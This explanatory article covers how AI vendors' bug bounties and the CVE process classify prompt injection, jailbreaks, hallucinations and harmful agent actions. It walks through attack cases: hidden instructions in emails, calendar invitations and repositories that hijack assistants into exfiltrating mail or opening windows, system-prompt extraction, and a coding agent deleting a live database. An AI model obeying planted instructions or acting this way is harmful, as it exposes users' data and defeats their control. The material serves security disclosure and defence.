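# How bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programs classify AI model misbehavior

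## What are bug bounties, disclosure programs and CVE identifiers?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its products. It is the paid form of a vulnerability disclosure program, which provides a published channel for such reports and rules for using it but does not itself promise payment. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw a shared identifier, called a CVE ID, so that everyone dealing with the flaw can be sure they are referring to the same one.

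These arrangements began with ordinary software. AI companies now run them too, and people use them to report both errors in code and model behavior, such as a chatbot ignoring its developer's instructions or an assistant emailing out private files. It is often unclear whether such a report describes a security flaw, and the answer affects, among other things, whether anyone at the company will act on it.

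The usual test comes from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that only people with permission can change the data or the system, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. For example, stealing a copy of a mailbox breaches confidentiality, altering the invoices in it breaches integrity, and locking the owner out breaches availability. The definition also covers behavior that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit" security policy, so people can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

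### One ordinary flaw, from discovery to advisory

On March 4, 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in GitHub, a service that stores code for companies and open source projects. Anyone with permission to upload code to a repository, even one they had just created, could run their own commands on the server that handled the upload. GitHub runs a bug bounty, and Wiz reported the flaw the same day. Wiz published an account of the case in *Securing GitHub*, and GitHub published its own in *Securing the git push pipeline*.

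Before any reports arrive, the vendor (the company that makes or runs the product) sets the scope of its program, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports. It may also offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advise vendors to offer safe harbor and to set the widest scope they can, since arbitrary limits don't stop real attackers.

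The finder decides whether to report the flaw and what to send. The agencies say an ideal report contains a write-up, an assessment of the impact and a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The vendor's staff then triage the report, which means they check it and decide how urgent it is. GitHub's team reproduced the attack within 40 minutes.

Vendors commonly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. GitHub rated its own flaw 8.7, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), using an older version of CVSS, rated it 8.8. Both scores are in the "High" band, although GitHub and Wiz each call the flaw "critical", which in CVSS means 9.0 or above. A CVSS score is not a measure of risk, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. NVD's base score reflects the built-in characteristics of a flaw and leaves out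 the circumstances of any particular organization that has it.

GitHub's engineers had a fix running on github.com at 7:00 p.m. UTC that day, 75 minutes after they identified the cause. GitHub says its whole response took under two hours, while Wiz says it was within six hours of the report; they may have measured from different starting points. The engineers then searched their logs for anyone who had used the flaw before Wiz did. The attack made the server follow a code path that github.com never uses in normal operation, so every attempt left a trace. All the traces came from Wiz's own tests.

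The vendor also decides the payment. GitHub promised Wiz one of the highest rewards in the history of its program. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research in which bug hunters complained of slow replies, limited feedback and disputes over severity.

The flaw then needs a CVE ID, its public number. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization authorized by the CVE Program, can assign one, and each CNA does so within a set area. Many CNAs, including GitHub, are vendors that number flaws in their own products. GitHub reserved CVE-2026-3854 on March 9 and published the record the next day. GCVE's *Remote code execution via git push option injection in GitHub Enterprise Server* (2026), a copy of the record in a public vulnerability database, lists the affected versions, credits the finder and classifies the weakness as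 CWE-77. The US nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of types of weakness, whereas each CVE ID identifies a single flaw. CWE-77 is command injection, in which a product builds a command partly from outside text and fails to neutralize characters that can change what the command does.

Customers learn what to do from an advisory, the vendor's public notice that a product has a flaw, with the affected versions and the remedy. Users of github.com didn't have to do anything because GitHub had repaired its own servers, but companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines had to update it themselves. GitHub released the patches on March 10. When Wiz published its technical account on April 28, it estimated that 88% of those installations were still vulnerable. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center,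 a long-standing clearing house for vulnerability reports, lists deployment as a separate phase because a patch protects nobody until the customer applies it.

Wiz chose to report the flaw, and finders usually have a say in when the details are published. GitHub decided nearly everything else, including whether the flaw counted as a vulnerability and how severe it was. The vendor decides first, but a national agency such as CISA may act as an intermediary, and anyone may dispute a CVE decision.

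### What the process takes for granted

The case went smoothly in part because the flaw was reproducible. The same upload did the same thing for GitHub's staff as it had for Wiz, so nobody had to argue about whether the problem existed.

GitHub could also specify exactly which versions had the flaw. The CVE record lists six ranges of version numbers, which customers can compare with the version they run. MITRE, which also takes requests for CVE IDs, warns applicants that a request may stall if it lacks a product name and a version. Wiz told customers to move to version 3.19.3 or later, but the record now lists 3.19.3 as affected and 3.19.4 as the first safe version in that series, so a customer who followed Wiz's advice could still be running an affected version.

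GitHub could also patch the flaw. It arose because GitHub's internal services used a separator character that users could also type, so the engineers changed the code to clean user text before passing it on. The CVE Program's rules call for an ID whether or not a fix exists. But the program still uses the idea of a fix to count flaws, and generally gives two problems separate IDs if the vendor could fix one without fixing the other.

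Triage staff have trouble confirming a flaw they cannot reproduce. If an advisory does not say which versions are affected, customers cannot tell whether the flaw concerns them, and if it also offers no remedy, they can do little except switch the product off.

### The AI failures that people report

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any documents the product supplies, all as text. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, MITRE's CWE entry for prompt injection, traces the weakness to this arrangement, because the model often cannot tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one.

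In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a flaw in OpsTree's REMS software let any logged-in user get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. The security company VulnCheck, acting as a CNA, assigned the flaw a CVE ID in November 2026. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists 29 records under the prompt injection weakness, and this one is the newest.

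In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, and the user is the victim. A GCVE record describes a case in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. An attacker could prepare a code repository that, once a user opened it, replaced the editor AI's system instructions with the attacker's own.

Planted instructions matter most when the model can act on them. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code. One common fear is data exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of private data to an attacker. For example, an email agent might read a planted message and forward its owner's private correspondence to the sender. Exfiltration doesn't require access to a mailbox or much autonomy. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a flaw in software from GitLab, another code-hosting company. The flaw let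 an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's internal task list.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block, such as weapon-making instructions from a chatbot trained to withhold them. The attacker is the user, and the attack need not touch anyone's account or files. Harmful output is a broader category that can occur without any trick, as when a chatbot answers an innocent question with a racial slur. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a nonexistent court ruling.

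The last kind is harmful action with no attacker. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up a test database, and the agent deletes the live one. This harms integrity and availability as an attack could, but nobody exploited anything, and the CVE definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit.

### Why these failures are hard to classify

MITRE calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual". Its example is a small tool that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two entries in the CWE catalog. A user who adds an extra instruction to the form gets the explanation plus some pirate talk about a parrot. If the same model is connected to a program that runs code, the weakness can give an attacker control of the machine, and if it is connected to email, the attacker may be able to steal the mailbox. A triager who looks at the damage would treat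 the first case as trivial and the other two as urgent, while one who looks only at the model would see the same flaw in all three.

Reproduction is also less reliable than it was for GitHub. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so MITRE advises developers to repeat each test several times, and to test again whenever they change the model or update its weights (the numbers it learned in training). If an attack works one time in twenty, a triager who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and might reasonably close a valid report.

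MITRE classifies prompt injection as a subtype of command injection, the type to which GitHub's flaw belongs. In both, outside text ends up working as an instruction. GitHub could patch its flaw by cleaning out one separator character, but ordinary language has no such character, and any sentence may turn out to be an instruction. Sometimes developers can restrict the surrounding product instead. The CWE tool needs only two catalog numbers from the user, so its developer can prevent the parrot output by rejecting all other input. A general chatbot has to accept free text. If a chatbot's system prompt contains a secret, MITRE suggests adding an instruction to refuse requests for it, or, better, keeping the secret out of the prompt altogether, which changes the product but not the model.

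Piao and colleagues describe two basic answers to the problem. One is to judge by the harm, whatever the mechanism. A command that leaks private data has exposed a vulnerability, whether it went to a database or to a language model. Vendors who take this view can keep their existing rules, since the loss of confidentiality is the same. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an April 2026 selection from the CWE catalog, gives this view some support. It lists 17 of the catalog's 944 weaknesses as relevant to AI, and only four of those appear in its category of weaknesses specific to the technology. The rest are familiar ones, such as missing authorization checks. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses common in most kinds of software.

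The other answer is to treat AI flaws as a distinct kind. Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, whereas a model follows statistical rules learned from data, and attacks on those rules can fall outside what security teams traditionally plan for. On this view, vendors need policies written for AI that define what to report. This approach better fits the difficulty of reproducing and patching AI flaws, and it covers jailbreaks and hallucinations, which a test based on stolen data and broken systems will mostly miss. But there is no agreed definition yet of what counts as a single flaw. MITRE concedes that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath them, and a program that cannot separate the two will struggle to determine whether multiple reports describe the same flaw.

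A vendor can combine these answers by using harm to decide what counts and sending AI reports to specialists. This still doesn't resolve the parrot case. Judged by harm, the parrot is hardly worth a reply, while the stolen mailbox is worth a great deal. But a vendor who fixes only the email product leaves the weakness in the model, where it can affect the next product built on it.

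## When do AI vendors treat prompt injection as a security bug?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all accept reports of prompt injection when an attacker uses it against someone else, for instance to steal their email. They generally reject reports from users who injected instructions into their own chats and got odd output. Anthropic's public bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so researchers have to infer from its general terms whether a report qualifies.

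Google and Microsoft rely mainly on an impact criterion, which accepts or rejects a report based on the harm it shows rather than the technique used. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, already used one, excluding the content of prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact" (quoted in TechTarget). Google's criteria, published that October, excluded wrong output with no "compelling attack scenario" (Google, 2023). The current rules are more specific about which harms count and the reward for each. OpenAI has also set a minimum success rate for the attack.

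### What each harm is worth

In October 2025, Google announced a vulnerability reward program, its term for a bug bounty, for AI products (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists the program's eight categories: "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data; sensitive data exfiltration; phishing enablement; model theft; manipulation of the context a victim's assistant uses; bypasses of access control with limited security impact; unauthorized use of a product; and denial of service against another user.

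The reward also depends on the product. Google has a flagship tier, which includes Gmail and the Gemini apps, a standard tier with products such as the coding agent Jules, and a third tier for most of its other AI features. SecurityWeek reported that the highest base reward is $20,000, for a rogue action in a flagship product. The same attack in a standard product earns up to $15,000. Exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. Phishing enablement and model theft earn at most $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The $30,000 in that title includes bonuses for exceptional reports.

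Google excludes direct prompt injection from its AI bug bounty, but it pays for reports of unauthorized actions or data theft caused by an injected prompt. Some press coverage wrongly reported that Google excludes all prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats two examples from Google's list of qualifying bugs. In one, an attacker indirectly injects a prompt that causes Google Home to unlock a door. In the other, an injected prompt summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account.

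A single technique can produce results that fall into several categories. Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted instructions in a Google Calendar invitation and got Gemini to delete the victim's calendar events, open the windows of the victim's apartment, leak emails through the browser and write toxic text. By Google's categories, the deleted events and open windows look like rogue actions, and the leaked emails are exfiltration. The toxic text would be a content issue, which concerns what a model says rather than what an attacker can do to someone's data or account. Google would probably reject a report of the toxic text, even though the attacker used the same technique.

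In *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click even once, the rating drops to Important. The lowest entry on the severity scale covers attackers who can only influence the model's output. Microsoft's security staff use the scale as a guideline and also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

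So Microsoft gives stealing and acting the same rating, while Google pays $5,000 more for acting, at least in flagship products. For Microsoft the click makes the difference, and it used to be worth a lot of money. These were the rewards in the December 2024 rules of the Microsoft AI bounty, which covered its Copilot assistant:

| Quality of the report | Critical | Important | Moderate or Low |
|---|---|---|---|
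| High | $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Low | $12,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

A poor report of a no-click attack earned as much as an excellent report of a one-click attack. The same rules excluded injections that affect only the attacker or produce output that only the attacker sees.

Microsoft doesn't regard the extraction of a system prompt, by any method, as a vulnerability. It would therefore have rejected the prompt leak in OpsTree's software, although that flaw has a CVE ID. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predates the AI program, accepted such reports only if the extracted prompt contained sensitive information. Google's rule fits an impact criterion better, since the harm depends on what is in the prompt. Microsoft's rule is reasonable if developers follow MITRE's advice to keep secrets out of system prompts,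 but some developers don't follow it.

### Security, safety and code

OpenAI has two public bug bounties. It opened the second in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*). The first item on the program's list is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and causes it to take a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information. The behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

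OpenAI's safety program covers the theft of email through a hijacked agent, although a breach of confidentiality would ordinarily be a security matter. This may be because another OpenAI rule directs researchers to the security bounty if a user can access data or features "beyond authorized permissions". A hijacked email agent stays within its permissions, because its owner has already allowed it to read and send mail.

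The choice of program affects the payment. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues whose finders also recommend a remedy. OpenAI raised the rewards for its security bounty again in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. OpenAI's staff may move a report between the two programs depending on "scope and ownership", so a finder can't easily predict which program would handle a report of a stolen mailbox. The classification may also affect the public record, since OpenAI (2025) excludes model behavior and content from its CVE assignments.

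The policy Anthropic posted on May 7, 2026 covers vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with "model content and responses", for which it provides a separate email address. A planted instruction could fall into either category, because it is text that works by changing the model's response, but the product's code carries out the resulting action, such as sending an email.

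Anthropic's policy treats ways around the permission dialog in Claude Code, its coding agent, as vulnerabilities. The dialog appears before the agent runs certain commands. (In May, Anthropic was working on a general fix and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates.) Anthropic therefore counts at least one boundary around an agent as part of the code. By analogy, an injection that makes an agent send email without the required confirmation has a good chance of qualifying. If the product was never supposed to ask for confirmation, Anthropic could say that the model gave a bad response. A finder would do well to report the missing check as the vulnerability and use the injection to demonstrate it.

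Finders also can't tell from the policy what such a report would earn, because it has no reward table or severity scale. The only amount it lists is $100, which Anthropic may pay when a report leads it to document a risk or when a third party fixes the flaw.

### One planted email under four sets of rules

Suppose an attacker sends an email containing instructions the recipient can't see, and the recipient's AI assistant reads it. The attack could have one of four results. The assistant might write a false summary of the email. It might send the whole mailbox to the attacker without the victim clicking anything, or only after one click. Or it might send the mailbox without a click, but in only three out of ten attempts.

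| Result | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False summary | Probably excluded | Last on the ladder | Unclear | Probably excluded |
| Mailbox sent, no click | Exfiltration | Critical | Accepted if it works half the time | Unclear |
| Mailbox sent, one click | Probably exfiltration | Important | Accepted if it works half the time | Unclear |
| Mailbox sent, no click, three tries in ten | Exfiltration, effect on reward unclear | Critical, or lower if hard to exploit | Below the safety bounty's threshold | Unclear |

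The vendors' rules come closest to agreeing on the no-click theft. It is nearly identical to Google's example of the emailed summary, and Google would pay a base reward of up to $15,000 for it in Gmail. Microsoft would pay between $12,000 and $30,000 under its 2024 rates. OpenAI would pay at most $7,500 if it kept the report in its safety program. Anthropic is the exception because it has no rule about prompt injection.

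The false summary is the hardest case to classify. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarize the email, the summary included a fake security warning. No data left the mailbox, and the attacker relied on the recipient to believe the warning and take the harmful action themselves.

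A line of false text in one summary probably falls outside Google's phishing category, which Google intends for persistent HTML injected into a Google-branded site. Microsoft's bounty rules might exclude it too, because they ruled out chat responses that are merely inaccurate. They also ruled out output that only the attacker sees, but that doesn't apply here. For OpenAI, it would depend on whether a summary is a "harmful action" and whether an assistant that only summarizes is an agent. Anthropic would probably call it a model response.

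The likely exclusions are hard to reconcile with an impact criterion. If a bookkeeper reads in a false summary that a supplier has changed its bank account, the loss could easily exceed the loss from a leaked mailbox. Google's March 2025 rules came closer to covering this, since they accepted injections into tools whose responses people use for decisions "that directly affect victim users". An outsider chose this error, which makes it different from the ordinary mistakes that vendors warn people about. One argument for excluding such cases is that the bookkeeper could have read the original email, but summaries are of little use to someone who has to check each one against the original. HiddenLayer, a security company that tested an earlier version of Gemini for Workspace, reported that Google viewed certain outputs as "Intended Behaviors".

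One-click theft is hard to classify because it isn't clear what counts as a click. The victim might click a link in the summary and send private data to the attacker's server, or approve a dialog that asks whether to send an email. The dialog at least gives the victim a chance to notice the theft, though not much of one if it is vague. Microsoft puts "one or more clicks" at the same level, while its 2024 bounty excluded attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", and it didn't say how to distinguish the two. Google's earlier rules let the reward panel pay less for attacks that require unusual interaction. OpenAI's safety rules don't mention clicks.

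It is similarly unclear whether the no-click theft really requires no interaction, because many planted emails do nothing until the recipient asks the assistant a question. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may succeed even without any direct input from the user, which suggests that it often does need some. If asking for a summary counts as interaction, most email injections would drop one level on Microsoft's scale. It makes more sense to count only what the victim has to do beyond normal use of the product, because an attacker can rely on people to ask for summaries but has to persuade them to follow a strange link.

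### A victim other than the attacker

The rules for prompt injection mostly require a victim other than the attacker, because people who inject instructions into their own sessions usually get only what they could have had anyway. The parrot talk from MITRE's catalog tool is an example of such self-injection.

Distinguishing direct from indirect injection is a rough way to apply this test and sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, a customer might type an instruction into a shop's support chatbot, which can look up orders, and receive another customer's home address. The injection is direct, but it harms someone else. Microsoft can handle this case because its ladder covers access to another user's data, regardless of who typed the instruction. Google's rules support either answer, because the attack is both a direct injection and an exfiltration of sensitive data. A panel that looks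 at the harm would presumably accept the report, but the finder can't be sure beforehand.

Vendors are less strict about requiring a third-party victim when an attack exposes their own secrets. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model through the model's ordinary interface as Critical, the same rating it gives a no-click mailbox theft. Google pays a quarter of its top base reward for model theft. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, even though extracting it may harm only OpenAI.

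### A crossed permission boundary

Triagers can often settle disputes over ordinary security reports by checking permissions. If the attacker read a file that the access rules should have kept from them, there is a flaw. The planted email is harder to classify because the assistant was allowed to read the mailbox and send messages, so no single step broke the rules. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it.

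For prompt injection, the boundary has to depend on who authorized the action. In the calendar attack, the apartment's owner had given Gemini control of the windows but had not given that control to everyone who could send an invitation. Microsoft's phrase "on behalf of another user" covers this case well enough. A stranger's invitation clearly shouldn't open the windows, so the attack violates at least an implicit security policy, and the CVE Program's definition includes implicit policies.

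The test becomes weaker as owners give their agents broader permission. For example, an email agent told to "deal with whatever comes in" might receive a message asking for last year's invoices and send them. The agent did its job if the message came from the owner's accountant, but it would have taken the same steps under the same permission if the message came from a thief. A triager would have to decide what the owner would have wanted, and access logs wouldn't help. Some vendors respond by assigning the risk to users who turn on broad permissions, as Anthropic does for one automatic mode of Claude Code.

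Permissions can still be a useful test when the product has an explicit control, such as a confirmation dialog or a list of approved recipients. An injection that bypasses such a control is easy to classify and usually possible to fix. The difficult reports concern products that had no such control.

### Demonstrated harm

Microsoft tells finders to create test accounts and play both attacker and victim, and Anthropic forbids attacks on any account that isn't the finder's own. "Demonstrated harm" therefore means showing that the harm could happen. This works well for exfiltration. The finder fills one test mailbox with made-up messages, plants an email containing the injection among them, and shows the messages arriving in a second test mailbox.

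Requiring a complete demonstration works badly for the false summary, where the harm depends on whether a person believes it. The finder wrote the fake warning, so they won't fall for it themselves. They also can't test it on other people, because Microsoft's bounty prohibits phishing and other social engineering against others, with good reason. The finder can show the false text and argue that somebody would act on it, but can't demonstrate that anyone would. A program that insists on a complete demonstration will therefore tend to reject attacks that work through human judgment, even when they are dangerous.

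Vendors do need to filter reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in a separate program for its open source software, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI, and it requires a working proof of concept. A language model can write a plausible description of an email attack in seconds, but it takes more work to record invented messages arriving in the wrong mailbox, and a triager can repeat that test.

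For false summaries, a vendor could ask for a smaller demonstration, in which the finder shows that a third party can reliably control what the victim reads without the victim seeing any sign of it. The triager would then judge how much damage false text there could do. This still involves judgment, as did Google's earlier program, whose staff considered abusers' likely motives when they assessed a report.

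### How often the attack has to work

All four vendors want reports that their staff can reproduce, but of these programs, only OpenAI's safety bounty is known to set a success rate. Microsoft asked for clear and reproducible steps in its 2024 rules, and Anthropic rejects reports that lack the detail to reproduce the issue. A finder who supplies the exact email and explains that it works three times in ten could plausibly satisfy both. Google defines its two top categories by the harm. Microsoft has a reliability condition for a different class of attack, in which someone uses a model's answers to infer its training data or other hidden information. Such an attack counts only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, which Microsoft does not quantify.

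OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 50%, but the most likely one is to save triagers' time. If an attack works 50% of the time, a triager who tries it five times has about a 3% chance of never seeing it succeed. Getting the same assurance takes ten tries for an attack that works 30% of the time, which is still manageable, but about 350 for one that works 1% of the time, which would be tedious by hand. Engineers testing a fix need just as many tries to be confident that the attack isn't failing by chance. A minimum success rate is therefore sensible, but 50% seems high, particularly for companies that can automate the testing.

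An attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more emails. If each email succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.3, two emails give the attacker a 51% chance, five give 83%, and ten give 97%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and the attacker doesn't need to succeed against any particular person. OpenAI's threshold would exclude an email that works only 1% of the time, but sending it to 10,000 people with the same assistant would yield about 100 mailboxes on average.

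Assuming that attempts are independent favors the attacker. An email that fails once may fail every time against the same person's settings, and repeated attempts give both the recipient and the vendor's filters more chances to notice. An attack that rarely succeeds is a much bigger problem if its failures leave no trace. Under Google's earlier rules, the panel's estimate of probability included the chance that the victim would discover the attack.

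The 50% threshold is also inexact because OpenAI doesn't define a single attempt. If a finder may count sending two copies of the email as one attempt, the three-in-ten theft succeeds 51% of the time and qualifies. Ten tries are also too few to tell whether an attack with a success rate near 50% meets the threshold. An attack that works half the time will succeed three times or fewer in ten tries about 17% of the time, and one that works 30% of the time will succeed five or more times about 15% of the time. Running the test a hundred times would give a finder with a result in this range a more reliable estimate before they report the attack or give up on it.

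A vendor could use an attack's success rate to set the payout instead of to decide whether the report qualifies. Google's earlier abuse program had a payout grid that awarded a high-impact attack up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Google had in mind obstacles such as having to guess a victim's ID, but the same grid would suit a model that obeys a planted instruction only occasionally. OpenAI's security bounty seems closer to this approach, since it pays a multiplier for high-quality reports and OpenAI stresses the value of a reliable proof of concept. OpenAI might therefore still pay something for the theft that works three times in ten if its staff moved the report to the security bounty.

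### When the vendor already knows

A report can pass all of these tests and still earn nothing, because bounty programs pay for new findings. Google's March 2025 rules excluded issues the company already knew about. Microsoft's 2024 rules excluded categories of flaws for which it was "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause.

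These rules are uncontroversial for ordinary software, since two reports of GitHub's separator flaw would have led to the same repair. For prompt injection, whether a report counts as a duplicate depends largely on how broadly the vendor describes the cause. If the cause is that models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, then every injection into a given model is arguably a duplicate of the first. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, so a vendor that described the cause this broadly could keep closing reports as known for years.

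The CVE Program's practice of counting flaws by their fixes suggests describing a flaw more narrowly than as "prompt injection." An assistant might send mail to new addresses without asking, or load images from an attacker's server with private data in the image address. These are separate flaws, and engineers can fix either without making the model less susceptible to prompt injection. A finder who names the control that failed gives the vendor something new to fix and makes the report harder to close as another prompt injection.

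## Why do most programs exclude jailbreaks and harmful output?

Anthropic's public bounty policy puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope, and Google and OpenAI also exclude jailbreaks from their public programs. Google said in October 2025 that it doesn't consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. None of the three companies argues that jailbreaks are harmless, but some of their reasons concern how much harm a jailbreak does, and others concern what a bounty team could do about it. These are good reasons for turning away reports of rude or mistaken answers. They are much weaker when the model helps someone build a weapon, and Anthropic and OpenAI run separate programs for such cases.

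### The attacker is the user

The victim test that vendors apply to prompt injection also rules out most jailbreaks. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a racial slur is the only person who sees it unless they post it somewhere.

The test works badly when the output helps the user hurt people elsewhere. If a chatbot gives someone a working method for making a nerve agent, the attack involves only that user's account, and the people at risk may never have used the product. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models to get help troubleshooting weapons and designing explosives.

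A jailbreak that produces a weapon recipe harms nobody until someone gathers the materials and follows it successfully, whereas an exploit that steals someone's email does harm as soon as the attacker receives the messages. The person reporting the jailbreak can't demonstrate that harm, and no vendor would want them to try. A program that accepts these reports therefore has to estimate how much the answer would help an attacker.

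### Information that is available elsewhere

Google's 2023 criteria excluded harmful uses of an AI product that are "already possible with other tools", such as asking a harmful question whose answer is already online. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly rules out jailbreaks that return information that is easy to find with a search engine.

Excluding readily available information makes sense in principle, since stopping a chatbot from repeating what is in an encyclopedia protects nobody, but the rule is harder to apply. A triager who would recognize a leaked password may not know whether a step in a virus protocol appears in textbooks. "Available" could also mean anything from the first search result to facts scattered across twenty papers. Microsoft's content rules handle scattered facts better because they cover output that "reveals or synthesizes" information that isn't readily available.

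In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A rater scores the jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The rater adds up the scores, but if the first is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the others. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly, but one that finds it today doesn't help them because every scanner detects it.

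When a company assesses what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, those tools include other companies' AI models. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. This is a fair way to decide which report to handle first, but a poor reason to leave the jailbreak unfixed, because if all five companies reason this way, the help stays available from all of them.

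### A supply that may never run out

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in 2024 that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent", according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*. In 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* still called full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. At $50,000 each, OpenAI's current reward for a universal biology jailbreak, a hundred would cost a vendor $5 million.

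Vendors can still make jailbreaks harder to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every leading model it tested, but that the time needed to break some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Seven hours won't stop a determined group, but it will put off casual users and give the vendor more time to notice the attempts.

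The number of jailbreaks also depends on how vendors count them. The CVE Program counts ordinary flaws by the fixes they need, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. A hundred jailbreaks might then need only a handful of fixes, and a vendor that counted the same way could pay once for each class.

### Retraining and patches

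In 2023, OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", in program rules quoted by TechTarget. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the company's 2026 safety bounty similarly requires a qualifying issue to have clear recommended steps or mitigations, because the program exists to reward bug fixes. Google has said that fixing content issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

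The vendors are right that the model itself is hard to fix. Whether it answers a question depends on a vast number of weights, so engineers have no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining can change other behavior as well. But vendors now run some safeguards outside the model, using classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Engineers can update a classifier much more easily than retrain the main model.

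Anthropic blocked a reported jailbreak in June 2026. Three days after it released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The classifier took longer than GitHub's repair of its separator flaw, which had no such side effect, but it was still much more like a patch than like long-term research.

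Vendors may most need to hear about the jailbreaks they can't quickly fix. Anthropic's draft scale lets raters increase a jailbreak's severity if engineers have no near-term way to stop it, whereas OpenAI's safety bounty counts the lack of a remedy against the report. OpenAI's approach is reasonable for a program that pays for fixes, provided the company has another channel for such reports.

### Single reports, feedback buttons and email

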